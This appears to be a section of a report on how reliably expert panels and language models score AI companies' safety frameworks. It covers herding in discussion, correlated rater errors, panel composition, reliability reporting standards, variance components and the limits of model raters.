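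Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 1985 Stasser and Titus asked groups to choose between candidates for a student office. When each member received only part of the information in the best candidate's favour, the groups usually failed to choose him, although together they knew enough to do so. A scoring team could make the same mistake. Suppose three raters all know that a company's safety framework lacks measurable thresholds, and each has also read a different document that would raise the score. They might spend the whole meeting on thresholds and agree on a score that is too low.

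### Estimates that converge

When people see each other's estimates, they converge, but their average doesn't necessarily get more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They were paid for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

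When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight fall to a peculiarity of the questions: most guesses were too low, and a few enormous ones pulled up the average that students saw. The students also became more confident.

An identity that Lorenz's group use explains how individuals can improve while the group doesn't:

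squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose a company deserves 40%, and three raters first score it separately and then see the average.

| | Separate scores | After seeing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 30, 50, 70% | 45, 50, 55% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Squared error of the average | 100 | 100 |
| Average squared error of the raters | 367 | 117 |
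| Variance of the scores | 267 | 17 |

Each column satisfies the identity. The raters are individually more accurate and agree much more closely, but the published average is still ten points too high. The range of scores has also become misleading, because it included the correct 40% at first but now starts at 45%. Lorenz's group found the same effect in their data, where the truth ended up closer to the edge of the students' range of estimates.

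Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that Lorenz's students had done poorly because they saw numbers without reasons. They let groups of eight to ten American undergraduates discuss each of 16 questions online for 90 seconds. Second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any. This is good evidence that discussion helps individuals. It doesn't show how much the average improved, because the figures measure the accuracy of individual estimates, which usually improves when the estimates converge, even if their average doesn't move.

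Whether the average improves seems to depend partly on who influences whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, a network with a dominant central member, or a control group without social information. Becker's dissertation of the same title (2018) reports that influence can improve the group's average in the equal network, while the result in the centralised network depends on whether the central person is accurate. Equal influence helps when people with better answers revise them less, as Dalkey had observed among his students in the 1960s.

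Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's centralisation also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. So there is no general answer to whether a panel should let its members influence each other, and results from trivia questions may not apply to judgments about safety frameworks.

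### Who speaks first

If panels follow whoever speaks first, a score could depend on something arbitrary, like the order of an agenda. Some older experiments suggest that groups do follow the first speaker. In a 1987 study by McGuire and colleagues, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But the first speakers had chosen to go first, so they may have been influential because they were more assertive.

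Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, avoided this problem by randomising whom they asked to speak first. They used 1,544 papers submitted to ICML, a large machine learning conference, and chose mostly papers that seemed borderline. For half of them, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. When a reviewer opened the discussion, their initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

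The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). If reviewers had followed the first speaker, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher, so a large effect in the expected direction is very unlikely. Many reviewers ignored the request, which weakens the test. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, so the request changed the opening speaker for roughly 44% of papers. Even among those papers, an effect of more than two or three points seems unlikely.

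This is the best evidence against herding in expert review, but the procedure may have prevented herding. All the reviewers had submitted a score and could read each other's reviews before anyone spoke. A panel that starts talking before scoring could behave differently.

The reviewers' scores did converge. The standard deviation of the scores for a paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. So even without herding, agreement measured after the discussion would have been higher than the agreement the reviewers had reached on their own. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion improved agreement within pairs of medical reviewers but not between pairs.

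### Seven raters who count as 2.5

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same teachers, worry about the same risks, or read an evidence file with the same gap. Statisticians describe this as a correlation between the raters' errors. If that correlation is r, the average of k raters is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

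The formula for the effective number of raters comes from comparing variances. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent raters has an error variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r), so seven raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 7 / 2.8, or 2.5, independent raters.

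| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 7 raters | 20 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

A panel can be worth at most 1/r independent raters, where r is the correlation between its raters' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand raters are worth fewer than four independent ones, so recruiting more people of the same kind soon stops helping.

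Shared errors also make raters agree more. In the earlier model of seven independent raters, where real differences and each rater's errors both had a variance of 1, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.50 and the panel's average had a reliability of 0.875. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the raters' scores correlate at 0.65. The Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes independent errors, then gives a reliability of 0.93, up from 0.875. But the error variance of the average is 1/2.5, or 0.4, so real differences account for only 1/1.4, or 71%, of the variance in the published scores, down from 87.5%.

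Analyzing the scores alone can't detect a mistake that the raters share. A second set of companies could have real differences with a variance of 1.3 and be scored by raters whose independent errors have a variance of 0.7. Those scores would also have a total variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.65, even though the 0.3 of variance that came from a shared mistake in the first set would be a real difference between companies in the second. A second panel could reveal the mistake only if its raters didn't make it too.

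The usual remedy is to consult people whose errors are likely to differ. Teplitskiy's group point out that experts in the same discipline tend to make similar judgments, so a reviewer who wants to be accurate should give more weight to scores from another discipline. The reviewers in their study didn't do this. They changed their scores in 48% of cases when the other scores supposedly came from their own discipline and in 46% when they supposedly came from a different one.

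### The AI Safety Index panel

Groupthink in Janis's sense is unlikely to explain agreement among the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers, because they graded separately and the Future of Life Institute describes no discussion among them. Groupthink is somewhat more plausible in teams that settle their differences through discussion, such as the one that scored the White House commitments, though there is no evidence that it happened there. That team calculated its agreement rate from scores given before the discussion, so groupthink during the discussion couldn't have raised the rate.

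The Index's reviewers could still make the same errors because they all worked from files the Institute had compiled. The Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Suppose a company writes that outside experts tested its model before release, but doesn't mention that they had only two days. Every reviewer who grades risk assessment may then give the company too high a grade, and their agreement would be no evidence that the testing was adequate.

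Six of the seven reviewers had also graded the previous edition. This helps with measuring change, because if a reviewer is half a grade too harsh on a company in both editions, the difference between the two grades is unaffected. But if the six share a mistaken view of a company, they will probably repeat it, and readers may take the stable grade as confirmation.

The Institute's reviewers come from several countries and include machine learning professors and governance specialists, but they are similar in other ways. Six of the seven hold university posts, and two belong to the same institute, Mila in Quebec. Stuart Russell directs a centre for research on AI that is compatible with human interests, and David Krueger initiated a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape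 their judgments".

Experts' views of these risks do seem to vary with their background. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
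| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap on the first statement is about half the scale. But only 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only about seven of them answered. Most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may agree with each other more than safety researchers in general do. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the groups differ, though it doesn't reliably measure by how much.

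Such differences could easily affect grades. The Index's grade for safety frameworks depends on how confident a reviewer is that a framework would prevent catastrophe. Reviewers who think catastrophe is likely will tend to have less confidence in any framework. A panel of them might agree on a D where engineers from industry would agree on a C, and both panels would have high reliability. The companies' ranking would probably change less than their grades, though it could change if the panels disagreed about which safeguards matter most.

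The rule against conflicts of interest keeps out people whose employers or investments give them a reason to be lenient, and readers would hardly trust a panel that included them. But it also keeps out many of the people who know from daily work how companies test their models. As a group, these people were the least worried in their responses to the first statement in Field's survey.

### Agreement among experts

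Experts may also agree because the evidence is clear, just as seven radiologists with the same training will agree that an X-ray shows a broken leg. Reviewers with different ideologies could all give Mistral an F for publishing no safety framework. A shared outlook also isn't necessarily a bias. Field found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, so perhaps people worry more once they understand the subject. It's also possible that people who are already worried are more likely to study it, and a single survey can't tell us which explanation is right.

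A panel of specialists can also be more accurate than a varied panel even when the specialists' errors are more correlated. Suppose seven specialists have errors with a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3, while seven people from more varied backgrounds have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1. The specialists are equivalent to only 2.5 independent raters and the varied panel to 4.4, but the error variance of the specialists' average is slightly lower, at 0.5/2.5, or 0.20, compared with 1/4.4, or 0.23. If the specialists' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average would be 0.29, and the varied panel would do better. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much they have in common besides their knowledge, and nobody has measured the variance or correlation of errors among people who grade AI companies.

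The reply is more convincing for some grades than for others. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau concludes from peer-review experiments that reviewers seem more dependable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. He also finds that evaluations vary systematically with who the reviewers are and what they know about the subject. If the same is true of grading AI companies, experts with quite different outlooks would probably all put Mistral near the bottom. Whether OpenAI deserves a higher grade than Google DeepMind depends more on how each reviewer weighs external testing against governance, so reviewers who share an outlook could agree on that comparison even if the evidence doesn't justify it.

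## How should a scoring scheme be tested for reliability?

Together, the published schemes contain most parts of a good reliability test. In the Transparency Index, two people score everything separately and the team reports how often they agree. The AI Safety Index uses outside experts, and SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score. A full test would combine these features and add a second panel that has no contact with the first.

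### Before scoring starts

The organisers first test the rubric on documents outside the sample. This is hard when a scheme covers every published safety framework, as SaferAI's does, but the organisers can use old versions and drafts. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, and Stelling and colleagues mention a draft of xAI's framework that included specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Three or four people score these texts separately, and the organisers then clarify the criteria on which the scorers disagree.

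Language models may help find unreliable criteria. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that different models classified the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Organisers could therefore have several models score documents with a draft rubric, then look first at the criteria on which their scores differ most. Sometimes the models will differ because a document is difficult, not because a criterion is badly worded.

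The raters then practise on the pilot documents and compare their scores. Whenever they agree on how to interpret a criterion, the organisers should add the decision to the written rubric, so that people who missed the training can apply it too.

Once the raters are trained, the organisers should freeze the rubric. If they have to change a criterion later, as happened in the White House study, every rater should score it again from scratch. The organisers should also report agreement with and without the changed criteria.

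### Two rounds of scores

Each rater scores alone, notes the passage each score is based on, and submits everything before seeing other raters' scores or reasons. The organisers store these first-round scores where nobody can edit them and calculate agreement from them, using a coefficient that suits the scale. The raters discuss their differences only after agreement has been calculated.

After the discussion, raters score again in private and give a reason for each change. These reasons show what the discussion achieved. Suppose raters change 50 scores. If they changed 40 of them because a colleague pointed out an appendix they had missed, the discussion probably made the scores more accurate. If the only reason they give for most of the changes is that the rest of the panel scored lower, it may have just made the scores more alike.

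The organisers then publish both rounds of scores. If raters agreed on 78% of company-criterion pairs before discussion and 96% after it, the 78% is the better guide to how often another rater working alone would give the same score. The 96% mainly reflects the panel settling its differences.

### A second panel

A second panel scores part of the sample with the final rubric, without seeing the first panel's scores or any record of its discussions. Its members should come from different institutions and preferably different professions, so they are less likely to share the first panel's mistakes. They go through the same two rounds, and the organisers compare the two panels' final scores. This comparison is the most direct way to find out how much a published result depends on who was on the panel.

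For SaferAI's ratings, the second panel could score 13 of the 65 criteria for all twelve companies, which would cover 156 of the 780 company-criterion pairs. Scoring two or three companies on every criterion would take about as long but provide little evidence about the ranking. The second panel should also collect its own evidence for a few companies, because two searches for the same company's disclosures can turn up different material.

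Scoring takes considerable time. Stelling and colleagues wrote over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, or about 130 per pair. If each score takes ten minutes (an assumed figure), a rater needs 130 hours for all 780 pairs and 26 hours for the subset. A second panel of three would need 78 hours in total to score the subset, plus time to read the frameworks.

### What to publish

In 2011 eight experts proposed the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which they wrote for medical research. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) has 15 items, and nearly all of them also make sense for safety scores. These are the ones that matter most here:

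| GRRAS asks for | In a safety scoring scheme |
|---|---|
| The population of raters | The kind of expert whose scores the panel should represent |
| The number of subjects, raters and repeat ratings, and the reason for it | How many companies, raters and rounds, and why |
| The rating process | What evidence raters had, and whether they could see old grades |
| Independence of the ratings | Whether anyone saw or discussed other scores first |
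| The raters' training and experience | Practice rounds, profession, knowledge of each domain |
| Reliability and agreement, with their uncertainty | First-round coefficients with confidence intervals |
| Detailed results, if possible | Both rounds of scores, under codes instead of names where necessary |

Wan and colleagues report several of these items for the 2025 Transparency Index, including the number of pairs and the independence of the two scorers, but they give the agreement rate without an interval.

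*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* suggests adding, among other things, a definition of the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis that counts as correct. Safety frameworks have no equivalent. The nearest substitute would be practice passages that experts outside the panel had scored in advance.

Organisers should read the checklist before they start, because some omissions can't be repaired later. For example, first-round scores can't be recovered once raters have overwritten them. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, concluded that researchers should settle five statistical questions in the planning phase.

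Research on essay scoring lacks a common standard for measuring and reporting agreement. The studies reviewed in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) used different coefficients, and some reported only their best result. The reviewers decided not to calculate an average, and they didn't calculate a formal reliability coefficient for their own coding of the studies.

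### Where the disagreement comes from

A single coefficient doesn't tell organisers what to fix. Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores among several sources instead of treating all error as one quantity, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. If every rater scores every company on every criterion, there are seven components:

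| Component | When it is large | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Some companies score higher overall | Nothing, since this is what the scheme measures |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher | Train raters, and use the same ones for all companies |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to meet | Nothing, if every company faces the same criteria |
| Company × rater | Some raters favour particular companies | Hide company names where possible |
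| Company × criterion | Companies have different strengths | Use enough criteria, and publish scores for each |
| Rater × criterion | Raters read a criterion differently | Rewrite the criterion |
| Remainder | Mistakes and everything else | Add raters, and check the evidence |

*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* applied this method to ratings of answers to creativity tasks. Differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings for one type of task and 57% for the other, while the remainder was about 14% for both. Someone running that scheme would know to improve the raters' instructions for the second type of task.

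The method cannot separate some components in a nested design, where different raters score different things. SaferAI's first round was nested because a different researcher scored governance, so high governance scores could come from better governance or from a more lenient researcher. Having both researchers score even ten of the same criteria would help.

### How many raters are enough?

Once organisers have estimated the variance components, they can predict the reliability of panels of other sizes. In an invented domain, each rater gives each company one grade on the grade-point scale. The variance between companies is 0.40, the variance in raters' severity is 0.05, and the residual variance, which covers everything else, is 0.30.

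For a ranking, the reliability of a single rater is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 0.57. For absolute grades, where differences in rater severity also count as error, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.30), or 0.53. Averaging the scores of seven raters divides the error variance by seven, which raises reliability to 0.90 for a ranking and 0.89 for absolute grades.

These are good values by most standards, but the panel still can't distinguish between companies with similar grades. The residual variance of each company's average is 0.30 / 7, or 0.043. The difference between two companies' averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is 0.29 and its 95% interval is about ±0.57. That is nearly two letter steps, such as the gap between a B− (2.7) and a B+ (3.3).

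| Raters | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute grades | 95% interval for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | ±1.52 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | ±0.88 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.89 | ±0.57 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.94 | ±0.41 |
| 26 | 0.97 | 0.97 | ±0.30 |

It takes 26 raters to narrow the interval to a single letter step. Few schemes could recruit that many qualified people, so it would be more realistic to publish the interval and treat companies within it as tied.

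All of these figures are valid only if raters' errors are independent. If 0.10 of the 0.40 variance between companies comes from errors that all the raters share, the interval for seven raters is ±1.05 instead of ±0.57, and no number of raters could bring it below ±0.88.

The second panel provides a partial check on whether raters' errors are independent. If they are, the averages of the two seven-member panels should have a correlation of about 0.90. A much lower correlation would suggest that the members of each panel share errors that the other panel doesn't, perhaps because of how they were trained or what they discussed. But with only twelve companies, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97, so the check would detect only a large problem.

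### Narrow questions and expert time

Narrow yes/no questions raise agreement between raters but can miss the quality of a practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for committing to an external audit and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

Alaga and colleagues warn that their broader criteria are hard to measure objectively, which may make grades inconsistent, and that few people could credibly apply them. Studies in other fields also find less agreement on interpretive questions. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), three language models classified the reasons readers gave for their literary judgments. Kappa was 0.70 for reasons about formal constraints but 0.40 for reasons about fit with a genre or style, and human coders showed a similar pattern.

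A scheme can include both factual questions and questions that require judgment, and report agreement separately for each. For example, raters might agree on 95% of companies when scoring whether the company commits to an external audit, but on only 65% when scoring how likely that audit is to uncover a serious failure. A pooled figure of 80% would hide this difference.

More criteria and more raters both take expert time, and the variance components help to choose between them. Suppose organisers can afford 60 scores per company. In another invented example, the variance is 0.30 for companies, 0.40 for company × criterion, 0.10 for company × rater and 0.40 for the remainder. The error in a ranking is then

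error variance = 0.40 / criteria + 0.10 / raters + 0.40 / (criteria × raters)

One rater with 60 criteria gives a reliability of 0.73, six raters with ten criteria give 0.83, and twelve raters with five criteria give 0.76. Six raters would need more time than one, because each has to read the frameworks before scoring.

This calculation treats the criteria as a sample of everything that could matter for safety. If organisers care only about the criteria in their rubric, companies' different strengths across criteria no longer count as error. Twelve raters with five criteria then reach a reliability of 0.96, but the scores cover only those five criteria.

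### Language models as raters

Language models could provide additional scores without using more of the experts' time. The closest test so far is *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute. Five models compared nine pairs of AI safety policy documents from governments and other bodies, rating each pair's similarity from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers rated two of the pairs. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average, which is a lot on a six-level scale, and the choice of model substantially affected the results.

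Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the researchers as high, with standard deviations generally within 1. But scores of 2, 3 and 4 from three raters have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by 1.3 points on average, so the models may be closer to the experts than the two descriptions suggest. The researchers also saw model-written summaries and comparisons before rating, which could have made them agree more. The study measured ratings of similarity, which is easier to define than adequacy, so it doesn't show how well models would grade a company's safeguards. All five models were open-weight, and stronger ones might do better.

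Results on other rubrics are mixed. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with an average kappa of 0.59. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other when judging task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. If this pattern also holds for safety frameworks, models would be better at finding commitments than at judging whether those commitments are adequate.

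### Consistent but wrong

A model that gives the same score every time may still score differently from experts, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures consistency and agreement with humans separately. It runs each model three times and compares the model's average score with human ratings. Some models are also inconsistent. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61% of cases.

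Running a model again can do little to improve reliability. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance, differences in the models' overall severity for 17%, and variation in each model's severity across particular essays or topics for 15%. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the remaining 8%, which came from differences between runs.

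The models' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be unreliable. Four sets of English essays allowed a better comparison, because two trained people had scored each essay. The best model's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two human scores on only one of the four sets.

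Model updates are a further problem for a scheme that compares companies over time. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. In a safety index, such a shift could look like a decline in companies' practices. Organisers can guard against this by having each new version rescore a fixed set of passages. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

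Organisers also can't determine a model's reliability from its scores alone. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones, so it reflected the set of answers more than the model's accuracy. Comparing the two sets of verdicts directly showed that the model credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the claims they contained. The answers often replaced a missing claim with a similar sentence on the same topic. Safety frameworks contain many sentences that resemble commitments, so a model with this leniency could give companies too much credit.

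Organisers therefore need scores that experts have given independently to test a model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) adds a model's answers to those of the experts and checks whether agreement in the group falls. This is a sensible test if the experts agree well. But in that study, their Krippendorff's alpha on multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, and adding a mediocre rater to such a group may not noticeably lower agreement.

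A model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, 2026) compared how people and models classified teachers' messages. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. But an independent expert who didn't know the source of each classification preferred the human version in 51.5% of comparisons and the model's in 48.5%. Only one expert made the comparisons, and another might have judged differently. A safety scheme could use the same blind comparison for passages on which its model and its panel disagree.

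### Why copies of a model aren't a panel

Seven runs of one model share the same training and will tend to misread a sentence in the same way, so they don't count as seven raters. Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

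*SynthAVE* (2026), which tests models on labels for online shopping, reports that errors correlate at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for the effective number of raters, seven configurations from one family would count as 1.7 independent raters and seven from different families as 2.3, so mixing families helps only slightly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

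Organisers who count each model's vote as a separate observation will be too confident. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, an analysis that pooled all the votes of ten models found a significant difference in 79% of simulated samples, compared with 52% for one that counted each item only once.

### The search agent in the Transparency Index

An AI agent helped search for evidence on six companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, but people did all the scoring, so the published agreement rate doesn't measure how reliably a model would score.

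Wan and colleagues used the agent partly to test how well it could do this work. It missed less than the human searchers for five of the six companies. For the sixth, Alibaba, the agent and the human searchers each found additional information on 16 indicators. But team members still had to review everything the agent found, and deciding whether it was relevant often required expertise. Wan and colleagues concluded that such agents are better suited to assisting human evaluators than to replacing them.

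Using a model to score AI developers' safety practices also raises a conflict of interest that essay scoring doesn't. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it researched. The human review limits the risk of bias, and nothing in the results suggests that the agent favoured Anthropic. But Zhu lists a preference for their own writing among model raters' known faults, and companies may use their models to help draft safety frameworks. A scheme that lets models score should use models from several developers and check whether any model gives its own developer higher scores than the other models do.
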